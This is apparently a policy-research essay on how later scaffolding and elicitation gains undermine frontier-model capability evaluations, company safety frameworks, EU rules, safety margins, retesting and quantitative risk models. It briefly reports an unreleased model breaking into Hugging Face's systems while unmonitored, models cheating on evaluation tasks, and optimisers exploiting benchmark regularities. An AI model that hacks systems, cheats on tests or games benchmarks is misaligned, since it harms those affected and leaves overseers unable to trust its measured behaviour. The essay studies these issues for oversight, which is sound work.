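*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ran 80 rounds in which a coding agent rewrote its own code. The system archives every agent that still works, including mediocre ones. It picks the next agent to modify from the whole archive, favouring agents with high scores and those with few descendants. A change that doesn't help at once can therefore still lead to a later improvement. The agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini. Versions of the system without the archive, or without self-modification, did worse.

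The starting agent was weak, though. The search apparently ended below the 62.2% that Pimpale and colleagues recorded for the best public scaffold with a version of the same model, but comparisons are rough because Zhang and colleagues tested most agents on only some of the tasks to save money. The search also selected agents by their scores on the same benchmark used to report its results. Zhang and colleagues found that the improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks, which is better evidence that they were real.

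Later systems select agents differently. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. *Self-Harness* (2026) makes minimal edits and checks whether each one breaks anything that already worked.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* reviews earlier work and describes mixed results on unseen tasks. In one SEAGym experiment, 39 of 40 updates were accepted, but success on the test tasks fell by 14.5 points. RRSI, which limits the size of each edit and accepts a change only after allowing for noise and cost, had reported gains on unseen tasks after 20 to 40 rounds. More rounds seem to help only if the rule for accepting changes is strict.

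### What a gain costs and where it survives

Once somebody has the software and a set of tasks with automatic checks, human labour is no longer the main expense. In the ARC experiment, the model's work on the code cost about $50 per lineage. With short trial runs and three rounds of five development games, the total is roughly $200, if those games cost as much to play as the others. In *VeRO*, two full passes over the command-line tasks cost about $360 and raised the number of solved tasks from 27 to 33, although the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. Both searches can be run through an API.

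A small company or a criminal group could afford such sums. But none of these searches started from the set-up a developer had used in a release evaluation, so they don't show how much a search would add to a careful set-up. The smaller gains for the more developed agent in *VeRO*, and the lack of any gain on Wang and colleagues' 34 unseen tasks, suggest that it would often add little. People have found much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3, where the official scaffold discarded useful context.

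Scores on unseen tasks can also overstate how well a search has worked. *Bad Genius* (2026) warns that an optimiser can exploit a regularity in how a whole benchmark is set up. This shortcut works on every held-out task from that benchmark but fails elsewhere. The paper therefore recommends changing the test procedure as well as the tasks.

A gain that is limited to one task can still be dangerous. Wang and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 write new notes, skills and tools while it played each ARC game, and its average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same limit on actions. With notes alone, it had scored 59.3. The model searched for improvements within the game it was trying to win, so they didn't have to work in other games. An attacker who can build a copy of one target can search in the same way, and a test of whether the resulting scaffold works on other targets would miss the gain.

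## How developers and regulators allow for later gains

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even though they know their tests miss some gains, such as those from an agent that refines its own prompts. They can test more thoroughly, leave a margin for what the tests missed, repeat the tests later, and prepare for a worse result.

Companies' published rules for these decisions include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under its framework, OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews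 the test results and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI's safety rules may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting them in August because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. It was still using the same ratings in November, when it released a specialised hacking model that it rated Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

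Company rules now have some legal force too. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it. In the EU, a company can follow the Code of Practice to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements for the most capable models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how it complies with both laws.

### How hard the evaluators try

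OpenAI wants its evaluators to measure the full capability an attacker could get from a model. They use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If the company plans to publish the weights, they should also fine-tune the model. Some of these tests need tools because the thresholds describe a model with tools. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can use tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, so a test without tools can't establish that a model falls short.

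The best available scaffolds can at most close the elicitation gap, so OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what people may later get out of the model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees that evaluations give a lower bound, but objects that their whole purpose is to find an upper one. The objection is fair, because a developer that knows only a lower bound on its model's capabilities has no grounds for calling the model safe, and so must allow for whatever more it may be able to do.

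Anthropic's rules of October 2024 required evaluators to assume that attackers might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. Evaluators had to test versions without refusal training and consider what a realistic attacker could add with scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 commits the company to giving the model scaffolds like those that others will probably build around it.

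The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires elicitation at the state of the art and adds two yardsticks. Evaluators must at least match the skill of the attackers in the scenario they are assessing. They must also match the scaffolds and tools that people will use with the model, including combinations that the company can reasonably foresee. Someone outside the company could check the second of these by comparing the test set-up with the products already on the market. ARC Prize's first test of GPT-5.6 Sol would have failed such a check, because it left out settings that ChatGPT already used. (ARC Prize was comparing models, so the Code did not apply to it.)

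Outside evaluators find it harder to allow for later gains because they may not know about a company's internal techniques. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for OpenAI in 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple scaffold with compaction. Both appeared to do worse than METR's own scaffold, and the model's time horizon was below an hour with Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's.

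METR could not rule out on its own that a better elicitation technique existed, so it relied on OpenAI's statement that the company had shared every technique and internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. Even an honest statement could cover only what OpenAI knew at the time.

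### How large the margin is

METR argues for a safety margin because many people work on scaffolds for a model after its developer has tested and released it. If the model scored just below a threshold, a modest improvement could push its score over the threshold before the developer had stronger safeguards in place. The developer should therefore act at a lower score, below the threshold by at least the improvement that people could plausibly make before the next test.

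One way to choose the margin is to look at past gains. In METR's GPT-4 experiment, METR's own scaffold work produced a gain about a third as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. A margin of one model generation would have covered that easily, but not the gains that outsiders later found on ARC-AGI-3, where the baseline was much weaker. The right margin therefore depends on how well the evaluators tested the model.

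METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a worked example of an allowance for the future, though it covers newer OpenAI models as well as better use of the same one:

1. Resample the test results many times, and estimate the model's time horizon and the past growth rate of OpenAI's models from each sample.
2. Project each estimate forward, starting the clock 60 days early in case OpenAI had equally capable models in internal use before the release.
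3. For each future date, take the value that 97.5% of the projections stay below.

This gave a horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay under 20 hours, which it still considered too low for a model to pose either of the two dangers it was assessing. These were speeding up AI research more than tenfold, and acquiring and defending its own resources.

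The 20-hour bound is about seven times the measured horizon, which is enough to cover the measurement problems METR found. Counting the runs in which the model cheated as successes would have raised the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out seven faulty tasks would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR acknowledged that the bound doesn't cover a sudden algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in training compute. It was also somewhat reassured that agents had usually done worse on messy real work than on benchmarks.

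Anthropic's policy once had a numerical margin. The first version, from September 2023, set the warning level for its tests a factor of six in effective compute below the danger level. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra training compute, so doubling both training compute and algorithmic efficiency quadruples it. The compute-equivalent gain is a similar measure, and it was above 5 for most of the techniques in Epoch AI's 2023 survey on the tests they suited. One or two of them could therefore have used up a sixfold margin in a single domain.

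The newer texts describe margins in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mentions "appropriate safety margins" and gives a practical rule, under which the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. The EU Code requires margins that allow for improvements after the assessment and for weak elicitation during it, but lets each company decide their size. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level.

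OpenAI applied its precautionary rule to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 1 September, after more tests, it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, on the grounds that "with the right tools and access" the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The rule gave the company 25 days of extra warning. But it works only if evaluators notice that they cannot rule out a capability, and a weak scaffold can make a model look too incapable to be dangerous.

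Outsiders have little chance of checking margins like these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the documents of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for an Anthropic policy that the company has since rewritten. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. If a company hasn't defined a threshold, nobody can tell how far below it a model is. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its document suggests.

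### What prompts a new test

A margin has to cover any gains made before the next test, so its size depends partly on the rule for retesting. Companies began with fixed intervals and have since moved to looser ones.

| Rules | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch better fine-tuning and tools |
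| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | As an aim, every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A new deployment that might reach a threshold, or a significant change to an existing one; other reassessments "as needed" |
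| EU Code, July 2025 | Good reason to think that the earlier justification no longer holds; a check at least every six months for the most capable models |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests, more frequent if progress is fast |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months |

Anthropic's rule of October 2024 dealt with later gains most directly, because accumulated new techniques were enough to require a comprehensive assessment even without further training. The company had doubled the rule's interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, low-quality elicitation. But months are a poor measure of progress in scaffolds. Outside teams needed only weeks to bring Claude Opus 5 close to a perfect score on the public ARC games. Under a six-month rule, the assessment would have come long after people had started using those gains.

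Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, in force since February 2026, replaced this system with Risk Reports, which assess the risk from all the company's relevant models, including some it has not released. The company can revise the rules between reports, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and on changes to the dates that reports cover. With regular reports, an old model doesn't go unreviewed simply because nobody has retrained it. But a report only includes gains from new scaffolds if somebody tests models with them or looks at the results of others' tests.

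Under OpenAI's framework, the company's own actions trigger most new assessments. A model needs one if OpenAI opens it to fine-tuning, releases its weights or adds significant features, and the change makes the old assessment no longer applicable. A new agent that substantially advances the frontier also needs one, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. But a customer who builds a better scaffold through the API does not change the deployment. For such cases, OpenAI makes a general promise to monitor progress in elicitation and reassess its evaluations as needed. It does not set a deadline or specify how large a gain would require a reassessment.

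The company has firmer duties for models covered by EU law. It says it decides every six months whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. Only a test with current scaffolds can show whether capabilities have changed, so the first exemption is circular unless somebody has run one. The second makes sense for a company's reporting, but customers can often keep using the older model after its successor appears.

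OpenAI's examples of reasons for an earlier update are further training, riskier uses or integrations in its own systems, and serious incidents. The Code's examples also include access to additional tools and more computing when the model runs, both of which can raise a score without any change to the weights. The Code also calls for less resource-intensive automated tests between the full assessments. OpenAI calls these light-touch evaluations and may run them when it updates a model or has reason to believe the model's risk has materially changed.

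### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had already changed a risk classification when it combined a model with more tools. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which joined the web browsing of an earlier product, Operator, with the long research tasks of another, deep research, and added a command line. As a precaution, it treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that rating, though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Three months earlier, it had released its reasoning model o3 without a High rating.

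OpenAI's framework describes biological tests that cover both the information a system gives and its ability to use tools directly, such as ordering starting materials over the internet, which a model that can only answer questions can't do.

The case doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because the weights had changed as well. OpenAI described ChatGPT agent as a new model in the o3 family. OpenAI's models were also already close to a High rating in biology, and the company had warned in the spring that they were on the verge of helping novices. The launch does show that a company can assess a whole product, including its browser and command line, and act on the result before release. An outside developer who connected the same tools to the model through the API would not have had to do the same.

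### When a downstream developer becomes responsible

Under EU law, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative test of whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure, a third of the legal threshold for that type of model applies instead.

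The test counts only training compute. Writing a scaffold, connecting a laboratory program or buying more tokens uses none, so these changes can never make someone a provider under this test, however much they raise the model's abilities. Most fine-tuning also uses far too little. Toolformer's fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the original training compute and would have needed more than 300 times as much to count.

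The Commission does not require each of the thousands of companies that adapt models to their own products to write a report on the risk of biological weapons. That would make little sense, because the original developer knows the model better and has the staff to test it. The Code requires that developer to consider the scaffolds and tools it can foresee others using. Other parts of the AI Act still apply to downstream products with high-risk uses, such as hiring.

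But this division of responsibility fails when the original developer can't see what others have built. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn about a specialised hacking scaffold, while the scaffold's builder, who knows what it can do, has no duty under the one-third test to reassess the model.

### Whether safety results carry over to a new scaffold

New scaffolds can also change how a model behaves, so a developer might have to repeat its safeguard tests as well as its capability tests. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models from six companies the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The scaffolds were a simple ReAct loop, one in which a second copy of the model criticised the first answer, and a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts, gives each to a separate copy of the model and combines the answers. The four sets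 of questions tested bias, truthfulness, flattery (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and whether the model refuses the right requests. After exclusions, the study had 60,112 scored answers.

On average, the share of safe answers changed by 0.8 percentage points with either ReAct or the critic, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

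Much of that drop seems to come from missing answer options. The map-reduce scaffold often passed a multiple-choice question to the separate copies without its options, so they worked on an open question, and only the final step received the options again. In a check of 150 questions, the options appeared in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step but in no more than five of the inputs at any later position. Question format can have a large effect. Models did 4.8 points better on the bias questions and 19.6 points better on the flattery questions when they answered freely than when they chose from options. Free answers were scored differently, so these gaps combine the effects of format and scoring.

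The effects varied much more between models than the averages suggest. On the flattery questions, map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and raised it by 18.8 points for Llama 4. A developer couldn't predict the result for its own model from tests of another developer's model. Gringras concludes that model safety needs to be tested in each specific configuration.

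That conclusion is hard to turn into a rule because nobody can test every configuration that customers will build. The results do suggest that scaffolds that split up a question need more attention than those that pass it on whole, because the pieces may leave out what made the request dangerous. A model that would refuse the whole request might then answer the pieces, although this experiment didn't test dangerous requests split up in this way.

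The study was also limited to fairly mild properties and measured no dangerous capabilities. The ReAct scaffold had a calculator, a text search over the question and a notepad, but no internet access, so it was far from a modern agent. Gringras worked alone and built the test software mostly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, though leaving that model out did not change the result for map-reduce. The choice of questions explained about 33 times as much of the variation in results as the choice of scaffold, which fits the small effects of scaffolds on coding tasks.

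### What a developer can do about a worse result

If a new test puts an old model above a threshold, the remaining choices depend on who has the weights.

| Step | Model behind the developer's API | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a gain | The developer can monitor requests and tool calls; others see only published results | Nobody sees private use; anyone can publish results |
| Testing again | The developer, and outsiders for as long as it offers the model | Anyone with enough computing power, for as long as copies exist |
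| Restricting use | The developer can add monitors, limit features or admit only vetted customers | Hosting companies can restrict their own copies |
| Recall | The developer can withdraw the model | Nobody can delete the copies that others have downloaded |

Open weights have an advantage in the second row because researchers can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, while a company can withdraw a hosted model or change the system around it. This helps people learn about a gain but not limit the damage. The EU Commission can order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open-weight model, such an order could stop official downloads but not the use of existing copies.

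Developers of open models have to rely on testing before release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible at biology, using web browsing, and at hacking, using a coding environment. OpenAI found that the copy did worse than its o3 model, which was below its High capability threshold. This imitated an attacker with full access to the weights better than testing the ordinary model would have. But the test used scaffolds from 2025, and the weights will still be available when much better scaffolds exist.

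For a hosted model, a developer can tighten safeguards step by step. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted security professionals and plans to expand access gradually. Monitoring can cover a larger group of users but requires more computing. In 2026 OpenAI introduced software that checks every token a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The software adds about 20% to the computing required, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

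During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Monitoring was not running on the model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. If a developer switches on safeguards only above a certain measured capability level, underestimating a model can leave it without them. The same can happen after release, when someone builds a better scaffold that raises the model's capabilities above the original estimate.

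The rules leave companies considerable freedom after a bad result. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and it published such safeguards with Astra's rating. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other company. Anthropic previously pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3 of its policy dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

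Stelling and colleagues found similar flexibility across the industry. Most companies use phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development, and often don't make clear who has the final say. The researchers accept that this flexibility may be practical when the technology is uncertain, but outsiders then can't predict what a company will do or tell whether it has kept its word.

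### Objections to margins and repeated tests

One common complaint is that any margin is arbitrary. Nobody can show that a factor of six in effective compute was better than four or ten. A wide margin also means monitoring models that are far below a threshold, which takes 20% extra computing, and applying stricter safeguards, which block some legitimate work. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer classed as high severity, and fixes have begun to come out. Delaying such work would leave flaws like these unfixed for longer.

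Still, a company that sets no margin is in effect using a margin of zero, which is hard to defend given the evidence on scaffolds. The company could at least base its margin on things evaluators can measure, such as how much a second team improves the score or how much past models gained after release. A specific number can be corrected if it turns out to be wrong, but a phrase like "appropriate safety margins" is much harder to learn from because no outcome would clearly contradict it.

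Repeated testing also takes time and money, and companies have dozens of models in use. Anthropic's move from three months to six shows that frequent testing is a burden. But rerunning a set of hacking tasks like AISI's costs a few thousand dollars, while a study in which volunteers do laboratory work can take months. A company could rerun the cheap automated tests whenever a notable scaffold comes out and reserve the slow studies for models whose scores have changed. The EU rules allow for this with their light-touch tests.

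Some people may doubt that late gains matter, because by the time someone has built a good scaffold for an old model, a newer model may do better with a plain one, and because defenders can use the same techniques as attackers. This objection often holds for hosted models, since an attacker who can choose freely would usually pick the newest model.

Attackers can't always use the most capable model, though. OpenAI's strongest protections apply to models rated High or Critical. An older model rated below High may have few safeguards against the same request, so a good scaffold can make it the easier one to misuse, even if it is less capable. Open-weight models are more worrying because users can remove their built-in safeguards. A late gain is harmless if the old model stays well below the dangerous level, or if attackers already have a better model that is equally easy to misuse. The developer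 has to test the old model again to know whether either is true.

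## How to put later gains into a risk model

A developer that sets a safety margin is guessing how likely a late gain is and how much harm it would cause. A quantitative risk model forces the developer to write both guesses down. In its simplest form, it adds up the expected yearly harm from a list of scenarios:

*R* = Σ *A*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ(*c*) × *L*ᵢ

*A*ᵢ is the number of attempts a year in scenario *i*, *q*ᵢ(*c*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds when the attacker has an AI system of capability *c*, and *L*ᵢ is the harm from one success. A scenario with 200 attempts a year, a 5% chance of success and $1 million of harm per success contributes $10 million a year in expected harm. If a better AI system raises the chance of success to 8%, the scenario contributes $16 million.

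### Where the release score enters

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models of this kind, for scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker, and they let AI capability change every factor in the product. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains how to break a scenario into measurable steps.

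In the cyber models, an attacker has to succeed at every step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The chances multiply, so small gains at each step compound. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of five steps succeeds 3.1% of the time. At 60% per step, the attacker succeeds 7.8% of the time, or 2.5 times as often.

The release score enters the equation through *c*. Anyone who keeps *c* constant for as long as the AI model is in use assumes that the headroom is zero, meaning that the evaluators found the best scaffold, nobody will build a better one, and no attacker will spend more on tokens than the evaluators did.

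### A worked example

A risk model can treat the capability *c* as uncertain. In that case *c* = *T* × *G*, where *T* is the time horizon measured at release and *G* is the factor by which people have raised it since. At release, *G* covers only what the evaluators missed. Later, its median rises because people build better scaffolds, and its spread widens because forecasts further ahead are less certain.

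Suppose a developer measures a horizon of 2 hours and has set its threshold at 8. The gain follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median gain is 2, and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 0.7. All these numbers are invented. The chance that the AI model is already over the threshold takes three steps to work out:

1. The gain needed to cross is 8/2 = 4.
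2. On the logarithmic scale, that lies (ln 4 − ln 2)/0.7 = 0.99 standard deviations above the median.
3. About 16% of a bell curve lies higher than that.

If the median gain reaches 3 after a year, the needed gain is 0.41 standard deviations above the median, and the chance of crossing the threshold is 34%.

If the yearly probability of a serious attack is 0.1% below the threshold and 1% above it, the estimate at release is 0.84 × 0.1% + 0.16 × 1%, or 0.24%. After a year it is 0.66 × 0.1% + 0.34 × 1%, or 0.41%. A developer that kept the score constant would have estimated 0.1% both times, so the risk is about 2.4 times its estimate at release and 4.1 times its estimate after a year.

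Multiplying the score by the typical gain would not have fixed this. The median horizon is 4 hours at release and 6 hours after a year, both below the threshold, so the estimate would have stayed at 0.1%. All the added risk comes from the upper part of the distribution, so more uncertainty raises the estimate even when the median stays the same. If the spread after a year is 1.0 instead of 0.7, the chance of crossing the threshold rises to 39%. Once the median itself is above the threshold, a wider spread makes crossing less likely.

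The lognormal curve puts 16% of the gains below 1, which is a flaw because nobody has to use a scaffold that makes an AI model worse. Setting those gains to 1 does not change the result here, because none of them crosses the threshold.

### What a retest changes

A retest lowers the risk only if somebody acts on the result. The developer may learn that the AI model has crossed the threshold or that it probably has not, but averaged over the possible results, the chance that it has crossed is still 34%.

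Suppose the developer retests after a year with current scaffolds, and the retest detects 70% of crossings. If it detects a crossing, the developer adds safeguards that bring the yearly probability of an attack back to 0.1%. The chance of an undetected crossing is then 0.34 × 0.3, or about 10%, and the risk is 1.9 times the constant-score estimate. A model that passes the retest still has a 13% chance of being over the threshold.

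| Situation | Chance of a crossing that nobody has dealt with | Risk relative to the constant-score estimate |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 16% | 2.4 |
| After a year, no retest | 34% | 4.1 |
| After a year, retest catches 70% of crossings | 10% | 1.9 |
| After a year, perfect retest | 0% | 1.0 |
| After a year, open weights, any retest | 34% | 4.1 |
| After two years, open weights, median gain 4.5 | 57% | 6.1 |

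The open-weight rows assume that nobody can add safeguards to downloaded copies. The last row also assumes that the median gain grows by 50% in the second year, although growth might well slow.

After a retest, the developer also has to shrink the distribution of gains, because the new score already includes some of them. If the new test puts the horizon at 5 hours, a further 1.6-fold gain is enough to cross the threshold, but applying the whole original distribution to that score would count the same scaffolds twice.

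### Whether a higher score means more harm

The example assumes that crossing the threshold makes an attack ten times as likely. If *P* is the chance of crossing and *r* is how many times as likely an attack becomes, the relative risk is 1 + (*r* − 1) × *P*. With an *r* of 3 instead of 10, the relative risk after a year would be 1.7 instead of 4.1, so the guess about *r* matters as much as the guess about later gains.

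*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on how test scores translate into real ability. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received a protocol.

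AI models were already beating experts on written biology tests, but 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant among all participants. The AI group also had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

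If crossing the threshold in the worked example multiplied the danger by 1.4, the risk after a year would be 1.14 times the constant-score estimate. If it multiplied the danger by 2.62, the risk would be 1.55 times that estimate. But the trial can't supply *r* directly, because it compared AI with no AI, while *r* compares a system above a threshold with one below it. The trial was also too small to reliably detect effects on such rare successes. At the completion rate Hong and colleagues observed in the internet group, it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

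The participants used AI models mostly through ordinary chat, and Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not hold once people add scaffolding and tools. That could matter in the cloning task, where the chat records show that the AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology, such as Biomni Lab, make far fewer errors in sequence analysis.

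Even if a better scaffold removed one obstacle, others would probably remain. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements and healthy cells better than text does. People who used AI more heavily also did no better at growing cells. A risk model therefore needs to link the score to success at each step separately, because a single link to overall success would leave out the remaining obstacles.

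### Measured gains as an input

The distribution of *G* could start from measured gains. The horizon ratios in the evidence so far run from about 1, when METR swapped its own scaffolds for the companies' products, to 6 or 7, when AISI raised the token budget twentyfold. The invented distribution, with 95% of its gains between 0.5 and 7.9, covers roughly that range.

Selective testing and weak baselines inflate many published gains, including some in Epoch AI's survey. In dangerous domains, published gains may be too low, because people who succeed there may not publish their results. A developer could test for both biases by choosing a set of AI models on their release dates, before anyone knows which will improve. It would then retest all of them a year later with the best scaffolds it can find, and count the models that gained nothing.

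A forecast can also extrapolate from past results. Pimpale and colleagues tested six forecasting methods on past data and drew separate lines for low and high elicitation. Their forecasts follow the best AI model at each date, so they include gains from new weights and would overstate *G* for one unchanged model. The gap between the two lines is a better guide because it reflects elicitation effort.

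### SaferAI's forecast

In March 2024, a small team working with SaferAI, an organisation that develops risk assessments for AI, attempted the forecast that this kind of risk model needs. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, wanted to know how the capabilities of an open or stolen AI model would grow as new enhancements appeared. They worked mostly from the compute-equivalent gains in Epoch AI's survey:

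1. They marked each gain down to fit an "average task". A web browser was worth about 20 on question answering, for example, and they counted it as 8.
2. Within each class of enhancement, they combined the gains with a guessed exponent for how well the techniques work together. Toolformer's gain of 7 raised the total for tools from 9 to 9 × 7^0.3, or 16.
3. They sorted the totals for the five classes from largest to smallest and multiplied them. They raised the second to the power 0.6, the third to 0.6², and so on, so that each additional class counted for less.
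4. They plotted the result against the dates on which the techniques appeared and fitted a line.

The line rose tenfold a year. By October 2023 the class totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, and the formula gives a combined gain of about 45,000. That result depends almost entirely on the 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues call arbitrary. With 0.3 the combined gain is about 1,200, and with 0.8 it is about 2.4 million. Yearly growth ranges from fourfold to fortyfold across the values they consider defensible.

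The central figure for the combined gain looks too high even by their own reasoning. They think it practically impossible for enhancements to bring GPT-2 up to GPT-4's level in competitive programming, which puts the gain there below 10,000. Competitive programming is not the average task, but a combined gain more than four times that limit is still suspicious.

Lifland and colleagues list several biases in their estimate. Newer techniques use more computing each time the model runs, so part of the trend reflects the extra computing. Combining techniques would also add less if the amount of computing were fixed. They probably missed many enhancements too, which would make their estimate too low. They expected these errors to roughly cancel out, but this is more an assumption than a finding.

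The forecast has two further problems when applied to a model whose weights don't change. Many of the tools, data and answer-choosing techniques involve fine-tuning. The prompting total also includes a gain of 26 from putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which any competent release evaluation already does, so the forecast measures growth from a much more basic setup than the one behind a release score.

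Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the number too seriously. They recommended experiments that combine many enhancements on one fixed AI model, and tentatively suggested forecasting test performance directly instead of compute-equivalent gains. Direct forecasts would also suit a risk model based on time horizons, because nobody has a reliable way to convert a tenfold compute-equivalent gain into hours.

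### Expert judgement

A risk modeller can also ask experts for estimates. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how AI would change the factors in one ransomware scenario. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those limits. They estimated again after a discussion led by people with strong forecasting records.

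If experts know how uncertain they are, those whose estimates are far from the group's average should give wider ranges. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts did this and others barely did. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. A distribution built from such ranges may well have the wrong width, and in the worked example, changing only the width raised the chance of crossing from 34% to 39%.

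Language models can provide estimates more cheaply than human experts. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts to produce estimates for the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, so the choice between human and model estimates could affect the result more than a year of better scaffolds.

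Hong and colleagues' trial is a rare case in which expert predictions can be compared with an outcome. Before the results were known, specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were far too high, but the ratio between them, 2.25, lies inside the trial's wide margin of error. The experts may have been wrong mainly about how hard the work was, and not always in the same direction, since novices grew cells much more successfully than the researchers had expected. A modeller who wants estimates of *G* could first ask each expert to predict the gains of older AI models, where the answers are known, and give more weight to the experts who do well.

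### What the published cyber models leave out

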